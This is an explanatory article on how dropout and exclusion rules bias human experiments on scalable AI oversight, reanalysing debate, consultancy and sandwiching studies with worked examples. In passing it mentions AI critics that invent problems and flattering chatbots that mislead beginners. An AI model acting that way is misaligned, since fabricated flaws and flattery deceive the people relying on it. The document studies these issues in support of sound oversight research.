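# Attrition and selection effects in human studies of AI oversight

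## What human oversight experiments measure and how data go missing

In an oversight experiment, people judge an AI system's output, and researchers who can check the right answers count how often those judgments are correct. These experiments are part of scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them. Developers already use human ratings to train their models, and a rater who cannot tell a sound answer from a merely convincing one will reward both. This becomes more likely as the work gets harder to check. To study the problem on a small scale, researchers pick a task on which the AI has more knowledge than the participants, give the participants some help, and see whether they reach correct judgments.

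Studies of human oversight lose data when participants quit, skip questions or fail checks, and when researchers remove some of those who finish. Attrition is the loss of participants or responses after a study has begun. An exclusion rule is a researcher's criterion for removing a participant or response from the analysis. The retained sample is what remains after both. When a paper reports that judges were right 75% of the time, the figure describes the retained sample. Whether it also describes people in general, or even everyone who started the study, depends on how the others went missing.

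### Protocols and designs

An oversight protocol is a procedure for helping a person judge an AI output. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a language model argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and another argued that the country had only supported exploratory research.

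The usual comparison for debate is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In the same experiment, other participants questioned one model that defended one of the two statements. Researchers commonly make the adviser wrong half the time, so that a judge who always believes it scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that, under those conditions, judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always believes it is as accurate as the model.

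Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing oversight protocols such as debate. The model is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts who check the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a relaxed version. Non-experts chatted with an unreliable AI assistant to answer specialised exam questions, and an existing answer key replaced the experts.

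Rater assistance gives human raters AI-written critiques, evidence or suggested labels while they evaluate outputs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, a fact-checking model searches the web and passes its findings to the rater. AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the critic can also invent problems.

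An interpretability user study tests whether explaining a model's behaviour helps people predict or judge that behaviour. Bowman and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which simple explanations made people trust an AI system more than it deserved, which lowered the joint performance of person and machine.

### Outcome measures

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct, and it means little without a baseline. One baseline is the accuracy of similar people working unaided. In Bowman and colleagues' exam-question task, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant. Carro and colleagues compared each judge's final answer with their own earlier one. Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but fell from 51% to 49% under consultancy.

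A gain over unaided accuracy can still come from deference to the model, so researchers also report the gain over the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts from the exam-question experiment and found that participants had shorter conversations on the questions they got right. They suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer, a strategy that offers no protection against the model's errors once it knows more than the person about everything. In their own preliminary experiment, people who could talk to the model may well have done better than they would have unaided, but they were right only 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

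Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. Bowman and colleagues offered participants five levels of confidence, measured the gap between stated confidence and accuracy at each level, and averaged the gaps. If people say 42% and are right 39% of the time, that level contributes an error of 3 points. Help can improve accuracy while worsening calibration. On the exam questions, the average calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points when participants had the assistant. Calibration matters for oversight because supervisors who know when they are likely to be wrong can ask for a second opinion.

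### One judge, from recruitment to analysis

Someone who sees a study comparing debate with consultancy on Prolific, a website where researchers hire paid participants, may not be allowed to take part. Carro and colleagues admitted only people whose first language was English and whose past work had a 95% approval rate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) drew on a pre-qualified pool of "Fact Checkers" and screened out people in Italy and Germany, where some of the task's links did not work. People excluded in these ways do not appear in any count of dropouts, because they never started.

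A qualification test comes next, and it can remove far more people than all the later stages. Adriano and van der Hoek (2016), in *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to find bugs in short pieces of code. Language models could not yet help with this, but the task resembles reviewing AI-written code. Of 3,000 people who consented, 1,698 took the programming test, 648 passed, and 497 completed at least one task. Those who passed reported an average of 7.8 years of programming experience, against 3.7 for those who failed. Less strict screening can have a similar effect. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment on how mock jurors assign blame for harm from AI systems, participants could retry the screening questions without limit, but the researchers encouraged anyone who struggled to give up.

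Ana passes, and a computer assigns her at random to the debate group. With enough people, random assignment to protocols makes the groups similar in skill, patience and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. A later difference in accuracy must then come from the protocol or from luck.

Participants can quit after they start a study. In the mock-juror study, 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up and 6 ran out of time. Fact-checking studies that pay crowd workers to rate the truth of public statements have lost many more. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), 355 of 681 workers abandoned the task, 126 failed its quality checks too often, and 200 finished. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a later, longer task that only 302 of 2,742 workers finished.

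A participant who stays in a study may still leave an item blank, and the software determines how that blank is recorded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants had ten minutes to decide whether a court case met each of several legal requirements. When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, so missing answers entered the data as approvals. If an AI assistant speeds people up, the unassisted group will have more of these automatic approvals, and unless the researchers flag them, they will be indistinguishable from deliberate ones. Blanks can also remove a person from one analysis but not another. Recchia and colleagues had to leave nine people who had not answered questions about their background out of one statistical model, but kept them in the main comparison.

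Attention checks are questions or tasks meant to detect people who are not reading or trying. Some are unrelated to the main task. The study with the "Fact Checkers", for example, scattered simple factual items through the session and excluded 4 of 424 people. Others, like those used by Carro and colleagues, ask about the content of the debate or consultancy that participants have just gone through. Whether someone passes this kind of check also depends on how clear and how long the text was. The debate and consultancy groups went through different texts, so their pass rates could differ even if they were equally attentive.

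Finally, Ana's answers reach the analyst, who may drop them because she finished too fast or shows signs of having used a chatbot. The mock-juror study lost 9 people to the ban on AI use and 4 to failed attention checks, which left 199 of the original 312. The researchers published every step, so readers can check the arithmetic. Other studies replace the people they remove. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an experiment on how the framing of a chatbot affects users' ratings of it, removed ten participants and recruited ten new ones, so the final count of 162 shows no loss. The researchers disclosed the replacement and reviewed submissions without knowing who had seen which framing. This keeps a reviewer's hopes for the result from influencing who is removed, but it does not help if one framing made people more careless than another.

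### Whom the result describes and whether the comparison is fair

Whatever happened to Ana before the random draw affects both groups alike. If the qualification test admits only experienced programmers, the debate and consultancy groups both consist of experienced programmers, so the comparison between them stays fair. But the test changes the estimand, the exact quantity a study aims to estimate, including for which people and tasks. The study measures the effect of debate on experienced programmers. That may be the right question if a company plans to hire such people as supervisors, but it becomes a problem if researchers or readers generalize the result to all humans.

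Losses after the sample is drawn also change the population studied, and they can make randomized groups less comparable. Researchers call attrition differential when groups lose different proportions of their members or different kinds of people. If weak readers give up on long debates but finish short consultancies, the debate group ends up with better readers and scores higher, even if debate helped nobody. Post-assignment exclusions, which are based on something measured after participants joined their groups, carry the same risk because the protocol may have influenced who failed the check. Attrition can also bias the comparison when two groups each lose a tenth of their members, if one loses its slowest readers and the other its busiest professionals.

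Methodologists divide these problems into threats to internal validity (whether the treatment caused the observed difference) and external validity (to which people and settings the finding extends). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments that randomize people's access to AI, lists differential dropout as a threat to internal validity. In its example, some control participants, who have no AI, leave because they find the tasks hard. This would make the AI look less useful than it is, because the control participants who remain are the stronger ones. The paper instead describes the result as an inflated AI effect, which shows how easily the direction of a bias can be misjudged.

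### Why the hard cases go missing

Participants sometimes quit because a task is too difficult, so dropout can bias a study's results as well as reduce its precision. Of the 106 workers who told Adriano and van der Hoek why they had quit, 69 chose "too difficult", 11 "too long" and 7 "too boring". The share who quit over difficulty rose with the length of the code, even though each question concerned only a few lines. The correlation was very strong (a Kendall's tau of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order) but rests on only eight pieces of code. Hobbyists and undergraduates made up 63% of those who quit.

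Other participants stay in the study but stop trying. Educational researchers call an answer a rapid guess when it comes too quickly for the person to have read the question. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* (Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy, 2019) followed 401 German pupils through 36 science questions and found that those with lower cognitive ability and smaller working memory began guessing earlier. Guessing also rises with the time already spent and with the length of the text. Yet an earlier study cited in the paper found no significant effect of a question's difficulty, because someone who guesses within seconds has seen how long the text is but has not read enough to notice that the question is hard. Pupils taking a test without consequences differ from paid adults, but a long debate transcript or a page of dense code looks forbidding in the same way.

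Some attrition is unrelated to the difficulty of individual items. In the longer of the two fact-checking tasks, nearly everyone who left did so at the first statement, and in the shorter one 184 workers left right after the opening questionnaire. These workers were reacting to the prospect of the whole job, so their departure changes only who judges the items, not the mix of easy and hard ones.

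Removing guessers does not restore the original sample either. Filtering out low effort would do so only if effort and ability were unrelated. In the pupils' results they are related, so the filter takes out more of the weaker participants and raises the average ability of those who stay. Dropping unsure answers has a similar effect. When Carro and colleagues kept only high-confidence judgments, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the judgments were left. They reported both the accuracy and the share of judgments kept. If unsure judges skip the question instead, the same kind of selection happens without anyone choosing it, and a reader sees only the higher accuracy.

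Abandoned questions also distort the comparison with the model alone. The model answers every question, including the ones people abandoned, so its score covers a harder set than theirs and the human contribution looks larger than it was. Researchers can rescore the model on only the questions people answered, provided they recorded which ones went unanswered.

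## How uneven dropout creates a false effect

Dropout can undo random assignment within minutes and badly mislead researchers, as Zhou and Fishbach (2016) showed in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*. They ran standard social psychology experiments with online participants, and in their first study between 30% and 50% of people quit before the end. In further experiments, dropout produced implausible results.

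In one study, some participants had to write about eyeliner and others about aftershave. Many people quit once they saw the task, and those who stayed in the eyeliner group weighed about 23 pounds less than those who stayed in the aftershave group. According to Collins's news report on the research, *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, women made up 43% of the eyeliner group and 30% of the aftershave group. American men weigh roughly 30 pounds more than women on average, so this 13-point difference explains only about 4 of the 23 pounds. The rest must come from other differences between the people who stayed, or from chance.

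Another experiment seemed to show that recalling a few happy events takes considerably more effort than recalling many. People who struggled to think of many events probably gave up, leaving only those who found it easy in that group.

The third false finding is more worrying because it sounds reasonable. The researchers asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them write an explanation of it, and then asked again. Explaining one's view seemed to increase support for gun control. But 36% of the group that had to write had quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody had quit the other group. For example, if a group of 100 people includes 50 opponents, and 36 people leave, 27 of them opponents, the opponents' share falls from 50% to 36% without anyone changing their mind.

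The researchers could tell who had left because they had asked for everyone's position at the start. Oversight experiments can do the same by recording judges' unaided answers first, as Carro and colleagues did before their debates.

Dropout is not always this high or this uneven. *Competition and moral behavior* (2023) pooled 45 online experiments with different designs and found average attrition of 7.9% in the groups that competed and 8.6% in the control groups. Only two of the experiments showed a clear difference between groups (p < 0.005), though chance alone would produce 0.2 such cases on average. Readers often cannot tell whether a study had high or uneven dropout. *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) reviewed all 131 experimental articles that one journal published between 2014 and 2021 and found that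 78 never mentioned attrition. Another 33 reported attrition, but only three of those clearly analyzed and accounted for it.

### How large the bias is

Let Y be a judge's accuracy or, for a judge who quits, the accuracy they would have had by staying. Let R be 1 for people in the retained sample and 0 for everyone else, so P(R=1) is the share retained. E[Y] is the average accuracy of everyone assigned to the group, and E[Y | R=1] is the average among those retained, which papers normally report. The error is the difference, E[Y | R=1] − E[Y].

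The covariance of Y and R, written Cov(Y,R), is positive if better judges are more likely to stay, negative if worse judges are, and zero if accuracy and staying are uncorrelated. Its definition, for an R that is always 0 or 1, is

Cov(Y,R) = E[YR] − E[Y] × P(R=1).

The product YR equals Y for people who stay and 0 for people who leave, so its average is P(R=1) × E[Y | R=1]. Substituting this and dividing by P(R=1) gives

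E[Y | R=1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y,R) / P(R=1).

The difference between the reported accuracy and the accuracy of the whole group equals the share of people lost multiplied by the difference in average accuracy between those who stayed and those who left. If few people leave, the error is therefore small unless their average accuracy is very different from that of the people who stayed.

An experiment compares two groups, and each has its own error. For debate (D) and consultancy (C), the bias in the estimated effect is

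Cov(Y_D,R_D) / P(R_D=1) − Cov(Y_C,R_C) / P(R_C=1).

If the two errors are equal, they cancel, and the difference between the groups is right even though both accuracies are wrong.

Suppose each group has 100 strong judges, who are right 80% of the time, and 100 weak judges, who are right 55% of the time, and that debate doesn't change anyone's accuracy. With everyone present, both groups score 67.5%. Now 40 weak judges in the debate group quit because the transcripts are long. The remaining 100 strong and 60 weak judges score (100 × 80% + 60 × 55%) / 160, or 70.6%, so debate appears to add 3.1 points. The formula gives the same result: the covariance, 0.025, divided by the share retained, 0.8, is 0.031.

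Recruiting more people would not remove the false gain. With 2,000 judges per group and the same pattern of quitting, it would still be 3.1 points, but its confidence interval would be narrower, so the result would look more convincing.

The derivation does not depend on why someone has R = 0. Suppose that nobody quits, but the researchers give the debate group a comprehension check on the transcript and drop the 40 weak judges who fail it. The debate group again scores 70.6%. A minimum reading time or a rule against unsure answers would have the same effect if it removed the same people. Researchers usually have the answers of the people they exclude, so they can report accuracy with and without the exclusions. When people quit, however, researchers have to make assumptions about answers that were never given.

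### Why equal dropout rates are not enough

Matching dropout rates in the two groups don't rule out a false effect, because the effect depends on which judges leave. In the example, the false gain came from losing weak judges in particular. If 20 strong and 20 weak judges had left the debate group instead, it would still have scored 67.5%, even though it lost a fifth of its members and the consultancy group lost nobody.

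Equal dropout rates can also create a false effect. Suppose that 40 weak judges quit debate because the transcripts are hard, and 40 strong judges quit consultancy because talking to a single adviser bores them. Each group loses 20% of its judges. The remaining judges score 70.6% in debate and 64.4% in consultancy, so debate appears to add 6.2 points, twice the false gain in the first example. Even if debate lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 points, it would still appear about 3 points better than consultancy.

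This problem was known long before anyone ran oversight experiments. Birnbaum and Mellers (1989), in *Mediated Models for the Analysis of Confounded Variables and Self-Selected Samples*, gave numerical examples in which a harmful treatment looked helpful even though both groups lost people at the same rate. Birnbaum (2004), in a review of research over the internet, gave the example of a workshop for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The workshop lowers students' scores, but it also gives them a practice test and advises those who do badly to skip the real exam. The students who would have done worst stay away, so the average score among those who take the exam can rise.

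An oversight protocol that gives judges feedback could drive weak judges away by making them realize how little they understand. To detect such uneven dropout, *Dropout analysis* (Reips, Overlander and Bannert, 2025) recommends measuring participants' background before introducing the experimental conditions, then checking whether different kinds of people left different groups. Like statistical tests for attrition, this check can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, because the people who left may differ in ways that nobody measured.

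Running the study in a laboratory would keep most participants until the end, because leaving in front of an experimenter is awkward. But Reips and colleagues point out that this can hide the problem. On the web, a tedious condition shows up in the dropout figures, while in a laboratory bored participants may stay and put in less effort, leaving researchers with a dataset that looks complete.

### People who would stay in either group

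Lo and colleagues sort participants into four types: those who would stay in the study whichever group they were assigned to, those who would stay only in the treatment group, those who would stay only in the control group, and those who would drop out of either. The first type is the always-retained subgroup. Random assignment spreads all four types evenly between the groups, so comparing always-retained people in the treatment group with those in the control group gives, in principle, the true effect for that type, whatever the dropout rates.

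The table applies this to the two main versions of the example. Each column of counts adds up to 200, the number of judges in each group.

| Type of judge | When 40 weak judges quit debate | When 40 strong judges also quit consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay in either group | 100 strong, 60 weak | 60 strong, 60 weak |
| Would stay only in debate | none | 40 strong |
| Would stay only in consultancy | 40 weak | 40 weak |
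| Would stay in neither | none | none |

In the first version, everyone left in the debate group is always-retained. The consultancy group contains the same kind of people plus 40 weak judges who would have quit if assigned to debate. These judges lower the group's score to 67.5%. Without them it would score 70.6%, the same as the debate group, and there would be no false gain. In the second version, both groups have 160 people left, but only 120 in each are always-retained.

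Each judge goes through only one condition, so researchers cannot tell which of the weak judges who finished a consultancy would have quit a debate. If researchers assume that debate never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left, they can estimate how many such judges there are and use that number to calculate bounds on the effect.

Estimating the effect on the always-retained subgroup also answers a narrower question than most readers have in mind. In the first version, 62.5% of that subgroup are strong judges, compared with half of the people recruited. The subgroup also depends on which conditions are compared. People who would finish the study whether assigned to a debate or a consultancy differ from those who would finish whether assigned to a debate or an unaided quiz, so two studies of debate with identical recruitment can estimate effects for different people. The narrower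 estimate may be acceptable to a company that wants to employ human supervisors, since people who cannot stand the job would leave anyway. But employers pay better than most experiments, so more people would stay.

### Persuading people to stay

Zhou and Fishbach also tested what they called a partial remedy. Before the study began, they told people what the task involved, asked for their worker ID on the consent form, and explained that quitting harms the research. According to Collins, participants also had to type out a promise to answer open-ended questions. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* (Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, 2023) reports that these steps cut attrition from about 50% to about 20% in a five-minute survey.

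Ritchey and colleagues tested a version of these instructions at two pay rates with 225 Prolific participants. The study took about half an hour, which is closer to the length of many oversight tasks. At $7.25 an hour, 44% of participants dropped out with minimal instructions and 36% with the fuller ones. At $14.50 an hour, about 23% dropped out with either. Doubling the pay raised the odds of finishing by a factor of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.8), while the instructions had no statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence that the instructions fail on longer tasks, because even the minimal version told people in capital letters that they had to complete both parts to be paid, and with only 51 to 64 people per group the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

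Keeping more people in a study limits how large the bias can be, but does not always reduce it. In the example of the 200 judges, suppose that 40 strong and 40 weak ones quit the debate group while nobody quits consultancy. Dropout is 40%, but the debate group still scores 67.5% and the comparison is fair. Now suppose the researchers raise the pay, and all the strong judges stay, but the 40 weak ones still quit because they find the debates too hard. Dropout falls to 20%, but debate now shows a false gain of 3.1 points.

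Researchers can also get impatient people to quit before random assignment. In what web researchers call the high-hurdle technique, they begin the study with something off-putting, such as a request for personal details or a page that loads slowly. According to Birnbaum, if this works, the groups stay comparable, but the result then applies to unusually cooperative people.

### A replication that could not get rid of the problem

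Joe and Leif (2020) repeated a consumer psychology experiment and described the results in *Data Replicada #6*, a post on the research blog Data Colada. The original study, with 149 participants, had found that people who think about scarcity rely less on price to judge quality. In the replication, one group wrote about three occasions when resources were scarce, and the control group wrote about three things they had done in the past week. Everyone then rated the quality of ten computer monitors, knowing only their prices. As in the original, ratings followed price less closely in the scarcity group. The difference was significant but much smaller, at 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.42.

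But many more people had quit the scarcity group. Joe read every written answer and marked those that did not sensibly follow the instructions, such as the one-word answer "good". He knew which group each answer came from, but not how the person had rated the monitors. Bad answers made up 23.4% of answers in the scarcity group and 11.1% in the control group, and the people who wrote them gave much less weight to price when rating the monitors.

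The 200-judge example has almost the same structure. Weak judges made up 37.5% of the remaining debate group and 50% of the consultancy group. Multiplying that 12.5-percentage-point difference by the 25-point difference in accuracy between strong and weak judges gives the false gain of 3.1 points. In the replication, the shares of bad responders differed by 12.3 percentage points. Even if the writing task had no effect, the scarcity group would show a weaker link between price and rated quality, by about an eighth of the difference between good and bad responders.

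Joe and Leif suspect that honest participants quit because they could not think of three real experiences of scarcity, while people willing to type anything stayed for the payment. In the example with the judges, the harder condition lost its weakest members and looked better than it was, but here it seems to have lost its most conscientious ones. Either could happen in a debate experiment. A careful judge who sees an hour of reading ahead may decide the pay is too low and leave, while a careless one clicks through and guesses, which would make debate look less useful than it is. The direction of the bias therefore cannot be predicted just from knowing which protocol is more demanding.

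Among good responders alone, there was no sign of the original effect. Real effects usually get stronger once researchers remove careless answers, so this counts against the original finding. But it is not conclusive, because the good responders who stayed in the scarcity group may differ from those in the control group. The original authors replied that the share of poor answers in their data did not differ between groups (p = 0.50). That is only mildly reassuring, because with 149 people, such a test has about an even chance of missing a difference as large as the one in the replication.

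Joe and Leif then tried a high hurdle in a new study with 2,101 participants. Before assigning anyone to a writing task, they warned half the participants about a tedious vowel-counting task, asked whether they still wanted to continue, and made them do it. They had also committed in advance to excluding people who counted badly. Total attrition fell sharply, but many more people still quit the scarcity group than the control group. They gave up and called the result "inconclusive".

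A hurdle of this kind makes groups more comparable only if it puts off the same people as the demanding condition. Counting vowels puts off people who dislike tedium, but not people who have no experience of scarcity to describe. For an experiment on debate, a closer match would be a full-length practice debate that everyone has to finish before the computer assigns them to a group.

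## Removing the strongest participants from a sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment and removed two of their ten participants for doing too well without help. They disclosed and explained the removals, so readers can work out most of how this affected the results.

### The experiment

The AI assistant in the experiment was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, hired five participants for each of two tasks and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

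The first task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The second used QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words. Reading one of these texts takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to ask the assistant, which had the full text, to find the relevant parts.

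Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. After each answer they saw the correct one, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked, though real supervisors have no such answer key. Anything participants learned about the subject would have raised their later unassisted scores and made the assistant look less useful. They seem to have learned little, because accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted round.

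The table shows average accuracy for the four participants the researchers kept in each group. For the "best method", the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picked one version.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
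| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant gained 18.2 points on MMLU and 28.2 on QuALITY compared with working alone. They also beat the model's best result by about 10 points on each task.

### Two participants who beat the model

One person in the MMLU group scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%. In the QuALITY group, one person scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. These two people were more accurate alone than the model at its best, and more accurate than the others were with its help. The gaps of 27 and 40 points are too large to be luck, since a score on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 to 5 points.

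Bowman and colleagues removed both people because sandwiching requires participants who lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their other interactions with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They called the removal a "real but unavoidable selection effect" and acknowledged that it made cases in which the assistant does not help at all harder to observe.

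### The results with all ten participants

With the fifth person included, average unassisted accuracy on MMLU is (4 × 57.2% + 84%) / 5, or 62.6%. On QuALITY it is (4 × 48.6% + 89%) / 5, or 56.7%. Excluding that person therefore lowered the unassisted averages by 5.4 and 8.1 points.

The assisted averages are harder to correct. The two excluded people had presumably completed the assisted round, since it came first, but Bowman and colleagues do not report their scores. The simplest assumption is that the assistant made no difference to them. The average gain for five people is then 14.6 points on MMLU and 22.6 on QuALITY, four-fifths of the gain for four. The next table shows how the gains change under other assumptions.

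| Excluded person's score with the assistant | Average gain, MMLU | Average gain, QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted (as published) | 18.2 | 28.2 |
| 100% | 17.8 | 24.8 |
| Same as without the assistant | 14.6 | 22.6 |
| Same as the model's best result | 10.9 | 18.1 |
| 0% | −2.2 | 4.8 |

The lowest and highest possible assisted scores give bounds on the gain for all five people, and the published gains exceed the upper bound on both tasks. Even a perfect assisted score would leave the gain below the published figure, because a person who starts at 84% can improve by at most 16 points.

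The bottom row is unrealistic, and the one above it would require a strong participant to copy the model instead of using their own judgment. The assumption of no gain may even be slightly pessimistic. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which people who outperformed the AI system tended to do even better when they worked with it.

The finding that the assistant improved people's accuracy holds under any plausible assumption. It is less certain on MMLU than on QuALITY, partly because the two rounds used different questions. Drawing an easier or harder set of 100 questions by chance adds a standard error of up to 6.6 points, which is large relative to the 14.6-point gain. The finding that assisted people beat the model also holds. If the excluded pair scored the same with the assistant as without it, the lead over the model's best result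 grows from about 10 points to about 12.

The premise that people alone are weaker than the model is less well supported. On MMLU, the unassisted average for all five people is 3 points below the model's best result and 5 points above the model's result when it is asked directly. On QuALITY, their average is still 10 points below the model's best result.

The exclusion may have had its largest effect on the paper's most striking number, an improvement of "up to 36 points". That figure compares group votes on QuALITY, in which confident answers counted for more. The four remaining participants scored 50% as a group without help and 86% with it. Their average confidence without help was only 38%. Under the voting rule, one person who is 80% sure outweighs three people who agree on another answer but are each only 42% sure. If the excluded speed-reader was confident as well as accurate, including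 their answers could have raised the unassisted vote far above 50%. Readers cannot check this without the individual answers.

### How participants used the assistant

Bowman and colleagues described several careful strategies from participants' notes, such as asking about each answer option separately and resetting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. But in the MMLU transcripts that Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed, participants sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on questions they got right (4.5 on average; p = 0.013).

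Recchia's team also used logistic regression to model how the odds of a correct answer changed with the number of messages. Each additional message was associated with a 7% reduction in the odds (p = 0.016). If a participant had a 75% chance of answering a question correctly, five more messages would correspond to a chance of about 68%. Participants were also less likely to be right when they sent more than one message (p = 0.042) or reset the conversation at least once (p = 0.039). Recchia and colleagues note in the published version that accuracy was highest when people did not consult the assistant at all.

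The pattern was stronger in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a better model. In that replication, correct answers came after an average of 3.6 messages, compared with 5.8 for wrong answers, and each additional message was associated with a 15% reduction in the odds of a correct answer. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy in either dataset.

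Recchia and colleagues suspect that the MMLU results came from participants answering from memory when they could and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy would not have worked on QuALITY, because participants could not know the answers to questions about a story they had not had time to read.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole MMLU result. Let k be the share of questions whose answer a person knows, and m the model's accuracy. With four options, someone who guesses when they do not know the answer scores k + (1 − k)/4. An unassisted score of 57.2% implies that k is about 43%. If the person instead accepts the model's answer to every question they cannot answer, their score becomes

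k + (1 − k) × m.

With k at 43% and m at 57.2%, the calculation gives 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that participants achieved. On QuALITY the same calculation gives 72.0%, almost 5 points below the actual score, so participants there must have done something more than the calculation accounts for.

The calculation assumes that people can tell when they know an answer, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they cannot answer as on the rest. The second assumption probably overstates the model's accuracy on those questions, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. If it does, participants must have contributed something beyond simple deference on MMLU as well.

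The transcripts cannot settle the question. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the same pattern would appear even if participants had cross-examined the model skillfully whenever they were unsure. The statistical tests also treat about 400 answers as independent, although they came from only four people. One talkative and inaccurate participant could produce much of the pattern. The p-values close to 0.05 therefore deserve little weight, though the replication makes a fluke less likely.

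If people did follow this strategy, those who already knew more gained less from the assistant. Subtracting the unassisted score from the assisted one gives a gain of (1 − k) × (m − 1/4). The excluded MMLU participant, who scored 84%, would have known about 79% of the answers and gained only 7 points. Removing knowledgeable people would then raise the average gain even if the assistant worked the same way for everyone.

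The person's advantage over the model would be k × (1 − m), where k is the share of answers the person knows and m is the model's accuracy. This advantage shrinks as models improve. Against a model that is right 90% of the time, people who know 43% of the answers would add about 4 percentage points. To limit the influence of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues chose questions for their own experiments that participants were unlikely to answer from memory.

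### Bias or a definition of the population

Whether the exclusion was a mistake depends on what the experiment was meant to estimate. If the aim was to measure how much the assistant helps people who know less than it does, the two excluded participants do not belong in the average. Their scores were within about 6 points of the expert estimates, which supports the researchers' view that they were not the non-experts the design calls for. But if a company wants to know how much the assistant would help the people it can hire, removing the best of them gives the wrong answer.

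Bowman and colleagues were clearly interested in the effect on non-experts, but they used the unassisted score to decide who counted as one. This is a weakness because that score is also one of the two numbers that determine the gain. They mention no cutoff chosen in advance, and they removed nobody for an unusually low score.

Every participant worked both with and without the assistant, so these exclusions left the same people in both conditions, unlike the dropouts in an experiment that compares debate with consultancy. But selecting people by their scores can still create a false gain through regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an unusually high or low score to score closer to their average the next time.

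Suppose everyone in a group has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, with or without the assistant. They answer 25 questions alone, and the researchers drop everyone who scores above 70%. About 15% of the group leave, only because they were lucky. The rest averaged 57.3% on those questions. When they answer new questions with the assistant, they average 60%, so the assistant appears to add 2.7 percentage points.

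This problem was probably negligible in the 2022 experiment. The two excluded participants were so far ahead that they would have stood out regardless of luck. It would matter more in a larger study that removed everyone above a cutoff, because many participants would score close to the cutoff.

Removing the weakest participants carries the same risk. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) excluded participants whose accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, which removed 7 of 60 medical students in one experiment and none of 32 in another. The rule was meant to eliminate random guessers, but it also removes people who tried and failed, so the average accuracy of those who remain overestimates that of all the students. The paper applied the rule only to results about individuals and kept everyone in its analyses of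 group discussions.

### Screening people before the experiment

To decide who counted as a non-expert, the researchers could have had each recruit answer 50 other MMLU questions alone before the experiment and put anyone who did better than the model into a separate group of strong participants. Luck would still affect who passed this test, but that luck would not carry over into either of the scores the researchers compared. Readers would also learn how common strong participants are. In the 2022 experiment they were 2 of 10, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56% of recruits.

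A test for screening out the strongest participants has to be long enough to tell people apart. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how chatbots that flatter their users mislead beginners, researchers gave 24 undergraduates a five-question machine learning quiz at the start and used the results to show that most of them were not experts. Five questions can reasonably describe a group, but they are too few for deciding whom to exclude, because someone who knows 60% of the material has an 8% chance of getting all five right.

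Researchers can also ask people what they know. *PaperTrail* (2026), which tested an interface for checking AI answers against scientific papers, excluded anyone who rated their familiarity with any of the papers above 3 out of 7, because they would have an "unfair advantage". A self-rating is less accurate than a test, but it does not depend on how people perform in the study. The researchers later removed 12 of the 38 people who took part, including some who rushed through without using the system and others whom technical delays had kept from engaging with it. A careful screening test does not prevent bias from exclusions like these.

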